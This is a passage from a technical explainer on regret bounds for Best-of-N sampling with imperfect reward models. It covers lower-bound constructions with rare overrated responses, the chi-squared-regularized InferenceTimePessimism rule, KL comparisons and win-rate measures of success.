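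1. $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_R)$ is the true reward that the sampler loses by imitating the comparator imperfectly. It is at most $R_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between them, which is roughly $E_M + \exp(-N(1-E_M)/M)$. Setting $M$ to $N$ divided by a logarithm makes the exponential negligible, and the inequality $E_M \le C/M$ then gives the term $R_{\max} \cdot C/N$.
2. $J(\pi_R) - \hat J(\pi_R)$ is the amount by which the reward model underrates the sampler's responses. The sampler accepts no response more than about twice as often as the comparator gives it, so this difference is at most about $2\sqrt{C} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, by the change of measure described earlier. Since $N$ exceeds $C$, the term $\sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ absorbs it.
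3. $\hat J(\pi_R) - \hat J(\hat\pi)$ is never positive. Both rules choose from the same batch, and Best-of-N takes the highest score in it.
4. $\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$ is the amount by which the reward model overrates the responses that Best-of-N returns. Since the density ratio of $\hat\pi$ never exceeds $N$, neither does its coverage coefficient, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error to $\sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$.

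The sampler and $M$ exist only in the proof, so nobody has to run the sampler or choose $M$. Best-of-N contributes the third difference. Because it maximizes the score, it matches a rule that knows the comparator, at least as measured by the reward model.

The bound of $N$ on the coverage coefficient of $\hat\pi$ is close to the truth. Suppose there are so many responses that their scores form a continuous range, and let $u$ be a response's percentile by score, from 0 to 1. Best-of-N returns a response at percentile $u$ with density ratio $Nu^{N-1}$, so its coverage coefficient is

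$$\int_0^1 \left(N u^{N-1}\right)^2 du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1},$$

or about $N/2$. Using the exact value would reduce the error term only by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

### Balancing the two terms

Take $C = 10$, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, and ignore constants and logarithms.

| $N$ | $C/N$ | $\sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
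| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Calculus gives the best value as $N = (2R_{\max}C/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})^{2/3}$, which is about 159 here. The sum at that point is

$$1.9 \cdot \left(R_{\max} \cdot C \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.19.$$

The regret floor for every selection rule is of order $\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2} \approx 0.03$, six times lower. At $N = 10{,}000$ the bound is about 1, the largest regret possible on this scale, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

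These figures show how the bound behaves but are not guarantees. With the constants and logarithms from the published proof, the best $N$ is about 770 and the bound is 0.49.

The difference between the exponents matters more as reward models improve. Halving $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ halves the floor, but it lowers the best bound for Best-of-N by only 37%, because that bound depends on $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$. A better reward model also makes a larger $N$ worthwhile, but tuning $N$ does not eliminate the difference between the bound and the floor.

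### A rare response that ruins a large N

An upper bound that grows with $N$ does not prove that performance falls, since the analysis might simply be loose. The first part of Theorem 3.2 rules this out. For every sufficiently large $N$, it gives a task with good coverage on which Best-of-N has regret of at least order $\sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, until the regret reaches a constant. The proof needs only three responses:

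| Response | Base-model probability | True reward | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1 - \frac{1}{C} - \frac{1}{2N}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Good | $\frac{1}{C}$ | 1 | $1 - \sqrt{C/2} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ |
| Overrated | $\frac{1}{2N}$ | $1 - \Delta$ | 1 |

Here $\Delta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ and 1, and the comparator always gives the good response. The reward model slightly underrates the good response, which adds $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/2$ to its mean squared error. The overrated response adds at most $\Delta^2/(2N) \le \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/2$, so the total stays within the permitted $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$.

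Best-of-N returns the overrated response whenever it appears among the draws, and the chance of that is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2N}\right)^N \ge 1 - e^{-1/2} \approx 0.39.$$

Each time, the method loses $\Delta$ relative to the comparator. The regret is therefore at least $0.39 \cdot \sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ as long as $\sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is at most 1.

For $C = 10$, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the overrated response has probability 1 in 20,000 and true reward 0. On this same task, Best-of-100 has regret of about 0.005 because it almost always finds the good response and seldom draws the overrated one. The regret rises to 0.39 with 10,000 draws and 0.99 with 100,000.

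The construction uses a different task for each $N$. On any one of these tasks, the regret levels off at $\Delta$ once the overrated response is almost certain to appear. The regret can keep growing over a long range of $N$ on a single task if that task has many overrated responses, each rarer and worse than the last. Suppose the base model gives response $i$ with probability $3/4^i$, the reward model's scores rise very slightly with $i$, and the reward model overrates response $i$ by an amount proportional to $2^i$. Each response adds the same amount to the mean squared error. Best-of-N picks the rarest response among its $N$ draws, which usually has a probability of around $1/N$, so the regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$. This growth can continue until $N$ is around $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$. Compared with the three-response task, spreading the error over many responses reduces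 the regret only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})}$.

### The limit of tuning

The second part of Theorem 3.2 shows that for every $N$, there is a task with a small coverage coefficient on which Best-of-N has regret of at least order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses one kind of task when $N$ is small and another when $N$ is large.

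For small $N$, the lower bound comes from the geometric comparator, against which every selection rule has regret of about $0.22/N$ in the worst case. For large $N$, an overrated response causes regret of at least $0.39 \cdot \sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. The first bound falls with $N$ and the second rises. They meet when $N$ is of order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{-2/3}$, where both are of order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$.

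The same argument gives the right dependence on $C$ if we replace the geometric comparator with the rare-set task from the previous section, where every rule has regret of at least $R_{\max}(C-1)/(4N)$. The worst-case regret for Best-of-N is then of order $(R_{\max} \cdot C \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)^{1/3}$, which matches Theorem 3.1 up to logarithms. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$, some task forces a regret of at least 0.03 whatever the choice of $N$. The published proof guarantees only that the regret is at most 0.49, so the theory determines how the worst case scales much more precisely than how large it is.

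Huang and colleagues show that knowing only $C$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is not enough to choose an $N$ that guarantees near-optimal regret. They conclude that Best-of-N may miss the optimal regret however much computation it uses, but their theorem lets the task depend on $N$, so it does not show that every $N$ fails on the same task. In the three-response example, Best-of-100 had regret well below $\sqrt{C} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, but a developer would have to know how rare the overrated response was to choose 100 instead of 10,000.

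These results also depend on measuring success by expected reward. The hard tasks rely on rare responses whose true rewards differ greatly from their scores, and such responses have little effect on win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that a well-tuned Best-of-N is near-optimal when success is measured by win rate.

### When a well-chosen N is enough

Best-of-N has a better guarantee when the comparator's largest density ratio, $C_\infty$, is small. Theorem 3.4 of Huang and colleagues states that for $N \ge C_\infty$ the regret is at most of order

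$$R_{\max} \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{N}{C_\infty}\right) + \sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

The proof is the same as before, except that it sets the cap $M$ to $C_\infty$. With $E_M = 0$, the imitation fails only if the sampler accepts nothing. The chance of that falls exponentially with $N$, whereas the corresponding term in Theorem 3.1 falls like $1/N$. Setting $N$ to about $C_\infty \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$ makes the regret at most of order

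$$\sqrt{C_\infty \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 \cdot \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})}.$$

This has the same form as the floor for all methods, with $C_\infty$ in place of $C$ and an extra logarithm.

On a right-or-wrong task, $C_\infty = C$ for the conditioned comparator, so Best-of-N is near-optimal when $N is well chosen. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.08 at $N = 50$, compared with 0.19 for the general bound at its best $N$.

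A direct count shows that right-or-wrong rewards also limit the damage from overrated responses. Suppose that right responses have reward 1, wrong ones have reward 0, and the base model is right with probability $p$. If a right response scores at most one half, or a wrong one at least one half, the reward model's error on it is at least one half. Such responses therefore have a total probability of at most $4\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ under the base model. Best-of-N can return a wrong response only if it draws a high-scoring wrong one or fails to draw any high-scoring right one, so its regret is at most

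$$\left(1 - p + 4\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2\right)^N + 4N\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2.$$

With $p = 0.1$, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ and $N = 50$, this bound is about 0.025. The regret can still grow with $N$, but a small $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ delays the growth. The bound does not apply to the three-response task because its overrated response can be partly right.

However, an error of 0.01 is hard to achieve on right-or-wrong tasks. A reward model that scores every response 0 or 1 and misjudges one in a hundred already has $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.1$. With $p = 0.1$, the direct bound is then above 0.8 for every $N$.

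If the reward is exact, Best-of-N does not get worse as $N$ grows. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) relies on this when it applies Best-of-N, with an exact right-or-wrong reward, to responses from a more elaborate sampler called VGB. It shows that the number of VGB samples needed to compete with the comparator grows at most in proportion to the response length.

#### Graded rewards

Theorem 3.4 may be useless when rewards allow partial credit, because $C_\infty$ can then be far larger than $C$. The geometric comparator with cutoff $I = 27$ also has $C = 10$, but its $C_\infty$ is $2^{27}$, about 134 million. The theorem would require at least that many draws, and with that many, $\sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is 116 on a scale from 0 to 1.

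Neither coefficient describes this comparator well. Theorem F.6 in the same paper bounds the regret using the smallest cap that keeps $E_M$ below a chosen level. Since $E_M$ is at most about $0.25/M$ here, the regret from missing good responses is roughly $0.25/N$ instead of $10/N$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms that depend on $N$ add up to about 0.06 at $N = 14$. The reward model's errors on the comparator's own responses add another $\sqrt{C} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}} \approx 0.03$, which is no longer negligible when $N$ is this small. So a graded task can be much easier for Best-of-N than either coefficient implies, if the developer can find the right $N$.

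### One setting with two jobs

Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of Best-of-N to its only setting, $N$, which controls both how widely the method searches for good responses and how far its output can move from the base model. Increasing $N$ widens the search, but it also lets the output move further towards rare responses with unreliable scores.

The right balance differs from prompt to prompt. Consider an easy prompt and a hard one:

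- On the easy prompt, half of the base model's responses are right. One response in a thousand is wrong but has the highest score. Best-of-N is right with probability $0.999^N - 0.499^N$, which peaks at 98.9% when $N = 9$.
- On the hard prompt, one response in a thousand is right, and the reward model correctly gives it the highest score. Best-of-N is right with probability $1 - 0.999^N$, which reaches 99% at about $N = 4{,}600$.

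If a developer uses the same $N$ for both prompts, the average accuracy is $\tfrac12(1 - 0.499^N)$, which is below 50% for every $N$. With $N = 9$ on the easy prompt and $N = 4{,}600$ on the hard one, it would be 99%. The expected score rises with $N$ on both prompts, so the developer can't tell from it that the easy one needs a small $N$.

Finding the best $N$ requires some information about true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues give a condition for it in terms of the score percentile $u$. If $r^*(u)$ is the true reward at that percentile, the expected true reward stops changing at the value of $N$ for which

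$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor $1 + N \ln u$ is positive above the percentile $e^{-1/N}$ (the 94th at $N = 15$) and negative below it. Increasing $N$ slightly therefore moves probability from responses below that percentile to responses above it. More draws help as long as the responses that gain probability are truly better, on average, than those that lose it.

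To solve the equation, a developer needs a sample of responses with both scores and true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues call this requirement a main limitation of their approach, and suggest using a stronger language model or a more expensive reward model to judge the true rewards. They propose calibrating only once to keep the cost down, but a single calibrated $N$ would still fail on one of the two prompts above.

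They also state, incorrectly, that the expected true reward under Best-of-N changes direction at most once as $N$ grows, whatever the true reward is. This does hold when the true reward rises and then falls with the score, as in the boiling-point example. In general it can change direction more than once, so a developer who finds one turning point can't assume it is the only one. For example, suppose that, from the lowest scores to the highest, 90% of responses have a true reward of 0.5, the next 9.9% have 1, the next 0.099% have 0, and the top 0.001% have 1. Best-of-N then has an expected true reward of 0.95 at $N = 40$, 0.06 at $N = 5{,}000$ and almost 1 at $N = 1{,}000{,}000$.

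## Can a selection rule stop reward from falling as N grows?

In Best-of-N, $N$ sets both the number of samples and how far the output can move from the base model. The 2025 paper that proved the limits of Best-of-N also proposes InferenceTimePessimism, a rule in which $N$ sets only the number of samples and a regularization strength $\beta$ controls how far the output can move. For any fixed $\beta$, the rule's guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows, a property called scaling-monotonicity.

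Consider a prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | Base-model probability | Reward-model score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overrated | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |

The reward model is wrong only about the overrated response, so $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = \sqrt{0.01 \times 1^2} = 0.1$. A single draw from the base model has an average true reward of 0.234. Best-of-N has an average true reward of $0.6 \cdot 0.99^N - 0.4 \cdot 0.9^N$, which peaks at 0.44 when $N = 20$, then falls to 0.22 at $N = 100$ and almost 0 at $N = 1{,}000$.

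### Linear weights above a cutoff

The rule starts from an objective that rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the base model. Write $\hat J(p)$ for the expected reward-model score of a distribution $p$, and $C_p$ for its coverage coefficient. The ideal output is the distribution that maximizes

$$\hat J(p) - \beta \cdot \tfrac12 (C_p - 1),$$

where $\tfrac12(C_p - 1)$ is the chi-squared divergence with the factor of one half.

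To find the solution, let $w(y) = p(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and consider moving a little probability to response $y$. The score term rises at the rate $\hat r(y)$ and the penalty rises at the rate $\beta w(y)$, so the net gain is $\hat r(y) - \beta w(y)$. At the maximum, this gain must equal some common value $\lambda$ for every response that $p$ can return. Otherwise, moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. A response that scores below $\lambda$ gains too little even at $w = 0$, so $p$ never returns it. The solution is therefore

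$$p(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot \max\left\{\frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta},\, 0\right\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. A response's weight is zero up to the cutoff $\lambda$ and then rises linearly with its score.

In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, all three responses score above the cutoff. The weights must average 1 under the base model, so $\lambda$ is the average score minus $\beta$, or $0.244 - 0.1 = 0.144$. The weights are 0.56, 4.56 and 8.56. Multiplying them by the base-model probabilities gives new probabilities of 0.50, 0.41 and 0.09, for a true reward of about 0.35.

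| $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Common | Better | Overrated | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.756 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 0.044 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.004 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a large $\beta$, the output stays close to the base model. The true reward peaks at $\beta = 0.044$, the largest $\beta$ at which the rule never returns the common response, and this peak is higher than Best-of-N reaches at any $N$. Reducing $\beta$ further only moves probability from the better response to the overrated one. The rule returns the overrated response almost half the time at $\beta = 0.01$, and always at $\beta = 0.004$ or below. The penalty therefore protects against reward hacking only if $\beta$ is large enough.

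### Computing the cutoff and drawing the response

Nobody can list all the responses of a real language model, so the rule has to estimate $\lambda$ and then sample from the resulting distribution. It works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ for which the weights $\max\{(\hat r(y_i) - \lambda)/\beta,\, 0\}$ average exactly 1 over these samples.
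3. Draw a second batch of $N$ responses and apply the rejection sampling described earlier, using these weights and the cap $M = (R_{\max} - \lambda)/\beta$, which is the largest weight that any response could have.
4. Return the first accepted response, or one more draw from the base model if there is none.

The second step has exactly one solution, because the average weight falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises. An algorithm can find it by sorting the scores and first assuming that all of them lie above the cutoff, which makes $\lambda$ the average score minus $\beta$. If this value is above the lowest score, the algorithm drops that score and solves again with the rest. Suppose 100 draws contain 90 common responses, 9 better ones and 1 overrated one. With $\beta = 0.01$, the first attempt gives $\lambda = 0.234$, which is above the common score of 0.2, so the common responses drop out. The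 remaining scores come from a tenth of the draws and add up to 6.4, or 0.064 per draw over all 100, so $\lambda = (0.064 - 0.01)/0.1 = 0.54$. This is below the lowest remaining score, 0.6, so the search ends. Sorting takes most of the running time, which is of order $N \log N$.

At $\beta = 0.1$ the cap is 8.56, so the rule accepts a common response with probability 0.07, a better one with probability 0.53, and an overrated one every time. On average, it accepts one in every 8.56 draws.

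A large $N$ does no harm here because InferenceTimePessimism stops early. Best-of-1,000 picks the highest-scoring response in the whole batch, which is almost always the overrated one. InferenceTimePessimism usually accepts one of the first 20 draws and stops. Extra samples only make the estimate of $\lambda$ more accurate and the fallback less likely.

The next table gives the expected true reward in the example, assuming $\lambda$ is exact and counting only the draws in the rejection step.

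| $N$ | Best-of-N | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.044$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Best-of-N is better for small $N$, partly because InferenceTimePessimism often accepts no response and falls back on the base model. The experiments in the paper that introduced the rule used one batch for both purposes and fell back on Best-of-N instead. That fallback makes sense when $N$ is small, because a small batch is less likely to contain overrated responses.

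Separate settings also help when one developer serves different prompts. On the easy and hard prompts from the previous section, Best-of-N with one shared $N$ averages below 50% accuracy. Suppose each prompt's rare top-scoring response (wrong on the easy prompt, right on the hard one) scores 1, the right responses to the easy prompt score 0.9, and all other responses score 0. With $\beta = 0.001$ and enough samples, InferenceTimePessimism answers correctly 90% of the time on the easy prompt and almost always on the hard one.

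On the easy prompt, many responses score nearly as well as the overrated one, so the cutoff rises to 0.898 and the common right answers receive most of the probability. On the hard prompt, only the rare response scores well, so the cutoff stays at 0 and that response receives all of the probability. These results depend on the margin between the scores. If the right responses on the easy prompt scored only 0.5, accuracy there would drop to about 50%.

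### The guarantee

Theorem 4.1 of the 2025 paper covers any $\beta > 0$ and any comparator with coverage coefficient $C$. If $N$ is at least of order

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta\, \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}}\right),$$

then the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} + \beta\, C + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{\beta}.$$

The second term accounts for the regret from staying close to the base model, and the third for the regret from relying on the reward model. Neither depends on $N$. The best choice is $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt{C}$, which makes all three terms equal. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{C} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, which matches the lower bound for every selection rule up to a constant. This choice requires on the order of $R_{\max}\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors,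 which is the worst-case minimum derived earlier.

#### Why it holds

The proof is short if $\lambda$ is exact and the rule samples from the ideal distribution $p$. The regret is then the sum of three differences:

1. $J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)$ is the amount by which the reward model underrates the comparator's responses. By the change of measure, it is at most $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$.
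2. $\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(p)$ is the comparator's advantage in score. Since $p$ maximizes the penalized objective, this advantage is at most the difference between the penalties, $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(C - C_p)$.
3. $\hat J(p) - J(p)$ is the amount by which the reward model overrates the rule's own responses. It is at most $\sqrt{C_p}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, which in turn is at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2} C_p + \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/(2\beta)$, because $ab \le \tfrac12 a^2 + \tfrac12 b^2$.

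The terms with $C_p$ cancel, which leaves

$$\text{Regret} \le \sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} + \frac{\beta\, C}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

In the proof for Best-of-N, nothing cancels the last difference, so it contributes $\sqrt{N}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. With the penalized rule, the reward model can still overrate the output more as it moves further from the base model, but the penalty grows fast enough to offset the overrating.

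The inequality in the third step also explains the word "pessimism" in the rule's name. It can be rearranged as

$$\hat J(p) - \frac{\beta}{2} C_p \le J(p) + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta},$$

and it holds for every distribution $p$. Apart from a constant, the rule therefore maximizes a quantity that never exceeds the true reward. It gets this protection without computing how likely any response is under the base model, since it uses only samples and scores.

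If the estimate of $\lambda$ is off, the weights average some $\alpha$ instead of 1 under the base model. Rejection sampling rescales them, and the result is exactly the ideal distribution for a strength of $\alpha\beta$. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, 100 draws contain no overrated response 37% of the time. If such a batch has 91 common and 9 better responses, then $\lambda = 0.136$, and the rule behaves as if $\beta$ were 0.108. The proof shows that $\alpha$ lies between 1/2 and 3/2 with high probability once $N$ is large enough. $N$ has to exceed $R_{\max}/\beta$ because weights can be as high as $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ while averaging 1, so a small share of the draws may account for most of the total weight.

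#### What the numbers look like

With the best $\beta$ and exact $\lambda$, the upper bound is $2\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, four times the lower bound of $\tfrac12\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ from the argument with a good or bad set. For $C = 10$, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the upper bound is 0.063, compared with 0.49 for Best-of-N at its best $N$ with the published constants.

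In the three-response example, the reward model is too inaccurate for the guarantee to be useful. A comparator that always gives the better response has $C \approx 11.1$ and a reward of 0.6. The recommended strength is $\beta = 0.1/\sqrt{11.1} = 0.03$, and the bound on regret is 0.67, which exceeds the comparator's reward. The actual regret at this $\beta$ is only 0.13.

### Why not penalize KL divergence?

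KL divergence is the usual penalty when developers train language models on human preferences. Replacing chi-squared with KL in the objective gives the solution

$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot \exp\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

in which weights grow exponentially with the score. In the three-response example, the KL solution earns at most 0.28, at $\beta \approx 0.25$, while the chi-squared solution earns up to 0.49. The scores are equally spaced, so if KL raises the better response relative to the common one by a factor of 5, it raises the overrated response by a factor of 25. With linear weights and $\beta = 0.044$, the common response has weight zero, yet the overrated response has only twice the weight of the better one.

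Sampling with exponential weights also takes many draws. Rejection sampling needs about as many draws as the largest density ratio, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that ratios under a KL penalty can be of order $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. Under the chi-squared penalty, the largest ratio is at most $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. For $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 22,000 for the KL penalty and 11 for the chi-squared penalty.

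A fair comparison of the KL and chi-squared penalties must let each use its own best $\beta$. In the four-response example described earlier for DPO, $n$ comparisons are not enough to identify which of two rare responses is good. If the reward model gives the wrong one the higher reward, the KL solution returns that response more often than the safe alternative once $\beta$ falls below $1/(2\log n)$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.07$, the KL solution returns the wrong response 56% of the time, and the chi-squared solution does so 0.5% of the time. But doubling $\beta$ reduces the KL rate to 3%, so this example alone does not prove that KL fails at every $\beta$.

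Suppose the base model gives each of two ordinary responses about half the time. Their true rewards are 0.5 and 0.4, and the reward model scores both correctly. One time in a million, the base model gives a response whose true reward is 0 but which the reward model scores as 1, so $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.001$. The comparator always gives the first response, so $C \approx 2$.

The KL solution needs a small $\beta$ to separate 0.5 from 0.4, but a small $\beta$ also greatly increases the weight of the worthless response. Its regret is lowest at $\beta \approx 0.06$, where it is 0.019. The chi-squared solution with $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt{C} \approx 0.0007$ excludes the second response and has a regret of 0.00035.

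The difference can be even larger. If the gap between the two ordinary rewards shrinks like $1/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$ as the reward model improves, the best regret under KL shrinks no faster, while the chi-squared guarantee shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues use both the chi-squared and KL penalties in their training method, $\chi$PO. With chi-squared alone, the solution can give a response zero probability, which breaks the formula that DPO uses to train a model without a separate reward model. Adding a KL term keeps every probability positive, and the largest density ratio remains of order $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. The KL term can be arbitrarily weak without changing the guarantee. InferenceTimePessimism does not train a model, so it can use chi-squared alone.

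### A monotone guarantee, not monotone performance

The true reward of InferenceTimePessimism can still fall as $N$ grows. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.005$ and exact $\lambda$, it is 0.22 at $N = 10$, 0.14 at $N = 100$ and 0.11 in the limit. For small $N$ the rule usually accepts nothing and returns a draw from the base model, which in this example has a higher average true reward than the rule's target distribution. This does not contradict the theorem, because the bound on regret is above 1 when $\beta$ is this small. The paper that introduced the rule acknowledges that performance may fall if it starts out better than the guarantee.

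There is a limit to such a fall. Using the base model as the comparator, and the fact that the penalized objective is quadratic, one can show that

$$J(p) \ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{4\beta}.$$

With $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the rule's limiting reward is therefore at most 0.025 below the base model's, whichever responses the reward model scores wrongly. Best-of-N has no comparable guarantee at large $N$.

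### Choosing β without knowing C or the error

A developer who knows neither $C$ nor $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ will probably miss the best $\beta$, but moderate mistakes weaken the guarantee only slightly. If $\beta$ is wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the bound rises from $2\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ to $2.25\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. If it is wrong by a factor of 10, which happens when the guess for $C$ is off by a factor of 100, the bound roughly triples.

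Actual performance can be more sensitive to $\beta$. In the three-response example, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$ each give about a third less reward than $\beta = 0.044$. The rule is too conservative at $\beta = 0.1$ and relies too heavily on the reward model at $\beta = 0.01$.

The designers argue that $\beta$ is nevertheless easier to tune than the $N$ of Best-of-N, because a developer can set $N$ as high as the budget allows and adjust only $\beta$. Also, knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is enough to tune $\beta$ for near-optimal regret, but not to tune $N$. Without that knowledge, choosing $\beta$ requires some information about true rewards, as choosing $N$ does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues report the same difficulty in training, saying it is unclear how to select the ideal strength from data.

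Sriraman and Block also separate $N$ from the regularization, using a simpler rule that returns a random response from the top-scoring fraction of the samples. This rule also has a regularization strength to tune.

### The price of caution

For a fixed $\beta$, no response can become more than $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the base model. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, a response with base-model probability 1 in 10,000 appears at most about 1% of the time, even if it is the only good one and the developer draws a million samples. This cap protects against rare overrated responses, but it also prevents the rule from exploiting rare good ones.

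Suppose the third response in the example really had a reward of 1, equal to its score. The samples and scores would not change, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the rule would still return it only 9% of the time. Its average reward would be 0.43, compared with almost 1 for best-of-1,000. A smaller $\beta$ would help, but the developer would have to know that the score was trustworthy.

The rule is also too cautious when the reward model already underrates good responses. If the third response were worth 1 but scored only 0.8, the penalty would discount it further, and the rule would return it 7% of the time. The designers accept that their rule may be overly conservative in such cases.

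Yu, Wu and Block (2026) make a stronger criticism in *From Curiosity to Caution*, although Block helped design the rule. They call it overly conservative in practice because it penalizes all atypical responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. This description is fair, since the penalty depends only on density ratios. Penalizing responses this way is also why the theorem can assume so little, since $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ contains no information about where the errors are. A less cautious rule needs more information about which scores to trust.

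In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found that the rule was robust to reward hacking but soon stopped improving as $N$ grew. Their analysis favors linear weights when many responses score close to the maximum, and exponential weights when high scores are rare. However, their formula for the rule makes each weight proportional to the score and omits the cutoff $\lambda$. In the three-response example, such weights would yield only 0.28, because they can never exclude the common response. If their experiments used this formula, the missing cutoff may explain part of the early plateau. The correct formula would still produce a plateau because of the cap on density ratios, but a developer could raise that plateau by lowering $\beta$.

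## Is Best-of-N still suboptimal when success means winning comparisons?

Huang and colleagues call Best-of-N suboptimal because, as the reward model improves, the method's worst-case regret shrinks more slowly than the lower bound for all selection rules, even with the best $N$. They measure success by expected true reward and the reward model's accuracy by squared error. Sriraman and Block (COLT 2026) instead measure success by win rate and the reward model's accuracy by how often it misorders pairs of responses. By those measures, Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

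### Counting wins and misordered pairs

The win rate of a distribution $\pi$ is the probability that its response $y$ beats a fresh response $y'$ from the base model, with ties counted as half:

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{P}\big[r^*(y) > r^*(y')\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{P}\big[r^*(y) = r^*(y')\big].$$

Regret is now $W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi)$. The base model's win rate is one half. The win rate of a single response is its percentile by true reward among the base model's responses. In the boiling-point example, answers A, B, C and D have win rates of 0.31, 0.76, 0.955 and 0.005.

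The pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ measures how often the reward model gets such contests wrong. It is the average error over pairs of responses drawn from the base model, where a pair's error is 1 if $\hat r$ and $r^*$ rank the two responses in opposite orders, one half if only one of them gives a tie, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the reward model misorders only the pairs that contain D exactly once, so $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.02$.

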